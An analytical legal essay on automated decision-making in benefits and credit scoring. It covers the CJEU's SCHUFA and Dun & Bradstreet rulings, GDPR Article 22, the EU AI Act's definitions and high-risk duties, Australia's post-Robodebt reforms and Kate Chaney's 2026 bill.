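SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because lenders decide for themselves what to do with a score. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract, the National Law Review reports. According to Verfassungsblog's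 *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR.

The data protection lawyer Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling puts duties on the agency as well as the lender. This closes a gap, since a lender may not know how the agency calculated the score. An organisation can't escape Article 22 just by having someone else take the final step. Scoring remains lawful under certain conditions, though, and the court left a German court to decide whether German law contains a valid exception.

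### Scores that select people for a benefit check

The lender used SCHUFA's score to judge whether OQ was likely to repay, which is what the score measured. A benefits office that uses a score to choose files still has to establish from evidence what each person is owed. This difference is consistent with the Dutch data protection authority's view that automated selection is not by itself an automated decision. Terry Carney, an emeritus law professor in Sydney, goes further in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), stating that predictions of suspicion are currently not "decisions" in Australian or EU law.

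That is probably right when officials examine the evidence independently, but too broad if they simply follow the score. A high correction rate doesn't show which they are doing. Suppose officials cut the benefit in 90 of 100 high-scoring files. The office could give the same files to other officials who don't know the scores. If they cut the benefit in 88, the score had little influence on the determinations. If they cut it in only 40, the first group probably drew strongly on the score, and the reasoning in the SCHUFA case becomes relevant.

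Selection can also delay a payment, as it did for new applicants for Dutch childcare benefit. If software imposes the delay without anyone considering the applicant's case, the delay might itself be an automated decision with a significant effect. The SCHUFA judgment doesn't settle this, because it concerned private contracts and the refusal of credit.

Rules other than Article 22 also limit how agencies select cases for checks. The Dutch data protection authority found that both Toeslagen and the student grants agency DUO had broken data protection law by treating people differently without justification, even though officials made the later decisions in the selected cases.

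### What an explanation has to contain

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, the Court of Justice considered what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

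The EU's top court ruled that a person can require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data (quoted by datenschutz notizen). The explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A complex description of an algorithm is not enough alone, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests (MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025)).

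The court also suggested that it could be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Using its points table, DUO could tell the 21-year-old vocational student in the earlier example that a university course would have put the score below the high-risk threshold. The student could then check whether DUO had recorded the right course and ask why the course mattered. But the explanation would not show that the course was a justified criterion.

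When a system combines a model with rules, explaining only the score can mislead. Suppose an office applies a rule that overrides every score and stops a payment because the claimant's address is missing. Describing what raised the score would not help the claimant, who needs to know that the address is missing. To explain the procedure it actually applied, the office has to record which rule decided the case.

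The GDPR guarantees this kind of explanation for automated decisions under Article 22. If an office persuades a court that using a score to select someone for a check is not a decision, it may not owe that person an explanation. Hogan Lovells notes that the Dutch authority published draft guidance on explanations in April 2026. EU lawmakers may also clarify the rules on automated decisions, though the firm doesn't expect them to become as permissive as Britain's.

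### What counts as AI under the AI Act

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may, but need not, adapt after deployment, so freezing a model's weights does not take it outside the definition.

The Act's introductory text excludes systems based only on rules that people have defined to carry out operations automatically. A program that applies an income limit written by an official is therefore normally outside the Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude basic data processing and very simple predictions, such as using a past average as a forecast, but they do not exclude all expert systems.

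The boundary is less clear between these examples. Rules that software has extracted from past cases probably count as AI, because they are not defined solely by people. DUO's table is harder to classify because both staff and past cases shaped it. The guidelines also exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression as basic data processing. Many government risk scores use logistic regression, so an agency might try to rely on this exclusion. But the guidelines are not binding, and it would be strange if the exclusion covered a model that learns from past investigations whom to suspect of fraud.

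### Duties for benefit systems and their start dates

The Act's high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. A tool that only selects claims for checking is a less obvious case, but the check is often meant to decide whether to reduce or reclaim a benefit. The high-risk list has no matching entry for selecting tax returns to audit.

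An AI system on the list is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A fraud score for a benefit claimant is profiling, so if the use is on the list, the duties apply even when an official makes the final decision.

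Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. A public authority that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them. Requiring overseers to have authority would address the problem in Australian aged care, where delegates could see an unsafe result but not change it.

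The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. It gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance, unless the design changed significantly. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main date to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the original start date may no longer hold. The Act's ban on certain kinds of social scoring has applied since February 2025.

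### Three designs that stop the same payment

A hypothetical European housing office could automate the decision to stop a €200 monthly payment in three ways. The first stops the payment if a claimant's reported income differs from the tax record by more than 10%. The second stops it if a learned model's risk score is above 0.9. The third stops it only if both conditions are met.

| Design | Does it count as AI under the AI Act? | Does Article 22 apply if software decides alone? | Does Article 22 apply if an official decides independently? |
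|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | Normally no | Yes | Normally no |
| Model only | Yes | Yes | Normally no |
| Model plus rules | Yes | Yes | Normally no |

If the income rule is added to the model, the AI Act still covers the system, because people did not define the whole procedure. If the income rule replaces the model, the Act no longer covers it. An official's signature can take any of the three designs outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but only if the official actually makes the decision.

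These legal differences don't reliably match differences in risk. Suppose the income rule alone wrongly stops payments to 500 people, and requiring a high score as well reduces that number to 40. The AI Act would then impose more duties on the less harmful design. Robodebt's averaging rule would also normally fall outside the Act, even though it produced many false debts.

There is still a reason to distinguish learned models from written rules. Learned models can reproduce bias in their labels and use proxies that nobody chose, so duties to examine training data make sense for them but would be pointless for a rule without training data. A lawyer can compare a written rule directly with the statute, but this helps only if someone does it and acts on the result, which the AI Act doesn't require for software outside its definition of an AI system.

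### Australia's existing rules and the July 2026 plan

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended making "business rules and algorithms" available for independent expert scrutiny, a phrase that covers both an averaging formula and a learned model. It also wanted agencies to explain their automation in plain language on their websites and to provide a clear path to review. The government accepted the recommendation to consider a common legal framework, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, and finished a public consultation in January 2025.

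Eighteen months later, on 20 July 2026, the Australian Government included such a framework among its AI safety priorities. Its *AI Consumer safety priorities* promises to "better regulate the use of automated decision-making within federal agencies", under the attorney-general's leadership. The wording mentions AI as one example of emerging technology, so it seems broad enough to cover simple rules. The announcement doesn't define the systems covered or explain who would enforce the framework. The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules* reported that industry minister Tim Ayres spoke of a "clear code of practice" across the public service. That phrase leaves open whether agencies would face legal penalties.

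The Australian government already has a mandatory policy on AI in its agencies, updated in December 2025. In *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026), the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney objects that the policy doesn't cover other automation, which makes up most automated decisions. An AI-only policy also gives agencies a reason to argue about whether a system counts as AI, as the health department did over the aged care algorithm.

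A broader but much weaker duty starts on 10 December 2026, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Privacy Act will require organisations to include details of certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* (2026) explains that the duty applies to any "computer program", not just AI. It covers programs that use personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, if the decision could significantly affect someone (techpartner.news' *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*). A score that sends claims to an official might therefore qualify even though it doesn't decide them. But claimants won't learn from a general statement in a privacy policy why a model selected them.

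Australia also uses a learned score that has large effects and that people can't appeal. The Job Seeker Classification Instrument, which Carney describes as a decades-old algorithm based on logistic regression, determines which employment services an unemployed person gets, from a self-service stream with little funding to extensive help for people with complex needs. Recipients must meet the obligations of their stream to keep their benefit. The classification is not final enough to count as a decision that a tribunal can review, and no error rates have been published. In May 2026 the government announced that it would replace the instrument. An approach like the European court's might have exposed the problem earlier, since the classification largely determines what happens next.

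### Chaney's bill

Kate Chaney MP introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 on 7 September. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would apply one set of safeguards across federal agencies, including a requirement that people can override automated results in high-risk cases and a right to fast review. The policy paper behind the bill explicitly includes both AI and systems that follow predefined instructions, so all three designs in the housing example would probably be covered if an Australian federal agency used them.

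The bill would also create a public register under the Commonwealth Ombudsman. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that researchers found automated decision-making at at least 23 agencies, only four of which disclosed it on their websites. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments. If the final text included this limit, it could stop some designs before they affected anyone, which would be a stronger protection than a right to complain.

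Chaney's paper also reports that in ordinary appeals over disability support packages, a tribunal would be able to order a new assessment but would have to let the department run the answers through the same tool again. As with aged care reviews, a new assessment could correct wrong answers but not an error in the formula. The paper proposes allowing an external reviewer to make high-risk decisions manually.

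The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own framework. According to Chaney in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), it has accepted the commission's recommendations on a legal framework and an auditing body but has implemented neither.

Chaney and Carney disagree about how much should be published. Chaney would publish system weights and test results, with limited exceptions for commercial secrets and for criteria that people could exploit. Carney wants full transparency in welfare, even if the government has to build its own software because suppliers refuse. The risk of exploitation partly justifies secrecy in fraud selection, where a dishonest claimant could avoid a known warning sign. It is a weak reason to withhold a formula that determines entitlement, because people should be able to find out what the state owes them.

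### Why Carney doubts that prevention will be enough

Carney argues that the usual legal remedies are too slow and too rarely used to deal with automated mass decisions. Only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached independent review. Tribunal members ruled against the scheme in around 210 decisions, and the government appealed none of them.

Preventing a faulty system from starting would protect far more people, but Carney thinks governments seldom allow the necessary scrutiny. Ministers usually keep large savings measures secret until they announce the budget. By the time claimants and welfare groups can comment, the treasury is already counting on the money. Officials may then consult people about details of a system they have already decided to build. Carney thinks public hearings before an independent body, like those for building approvals, would probably work, but no government has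 seriously considered them because of the cost and delay. A more realistic option is to start every such measure as a trial and accept that the expected savings may shrink.

Carney also opposes reserving stronger safeguards for high-risk systems, as both the AI Act and Chaney's bill do in different ways. Services Australia's computers misapplied the law when earnings overlapped two payment fortnights, causing at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. The error in any one fortnight could be small, so an official who rated the risk of a single calculation would probably call it low. However, a hypothetical error of A$6 a fortnight would total A$1,560 per person over ten years, or A$156 million across 100,000 people.

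This is a strong objection to rating a system by the harm from one decision. It is less persuasive against setting priorities at all, since an office could consider how many people a rule affects and for how long. A regulator with limited staff must choose what to examine first, and requiring an official to approve every routine medical rebate would waste time and improve few decisions.

Carney instead proposes a regulator with enforcement powers that looks at all the harm a system causes. Chaney would give the oversight role to the Ombudsman. A 2025 law requires agency heads and staff to help with the Ombudsman's investigations and expands access to their records. Carney welcomes the law but doubts it is enough, because the Ombudsman's office did not use the considerable powers it already had and left its doubts about Robodebt's legality out of its reports.
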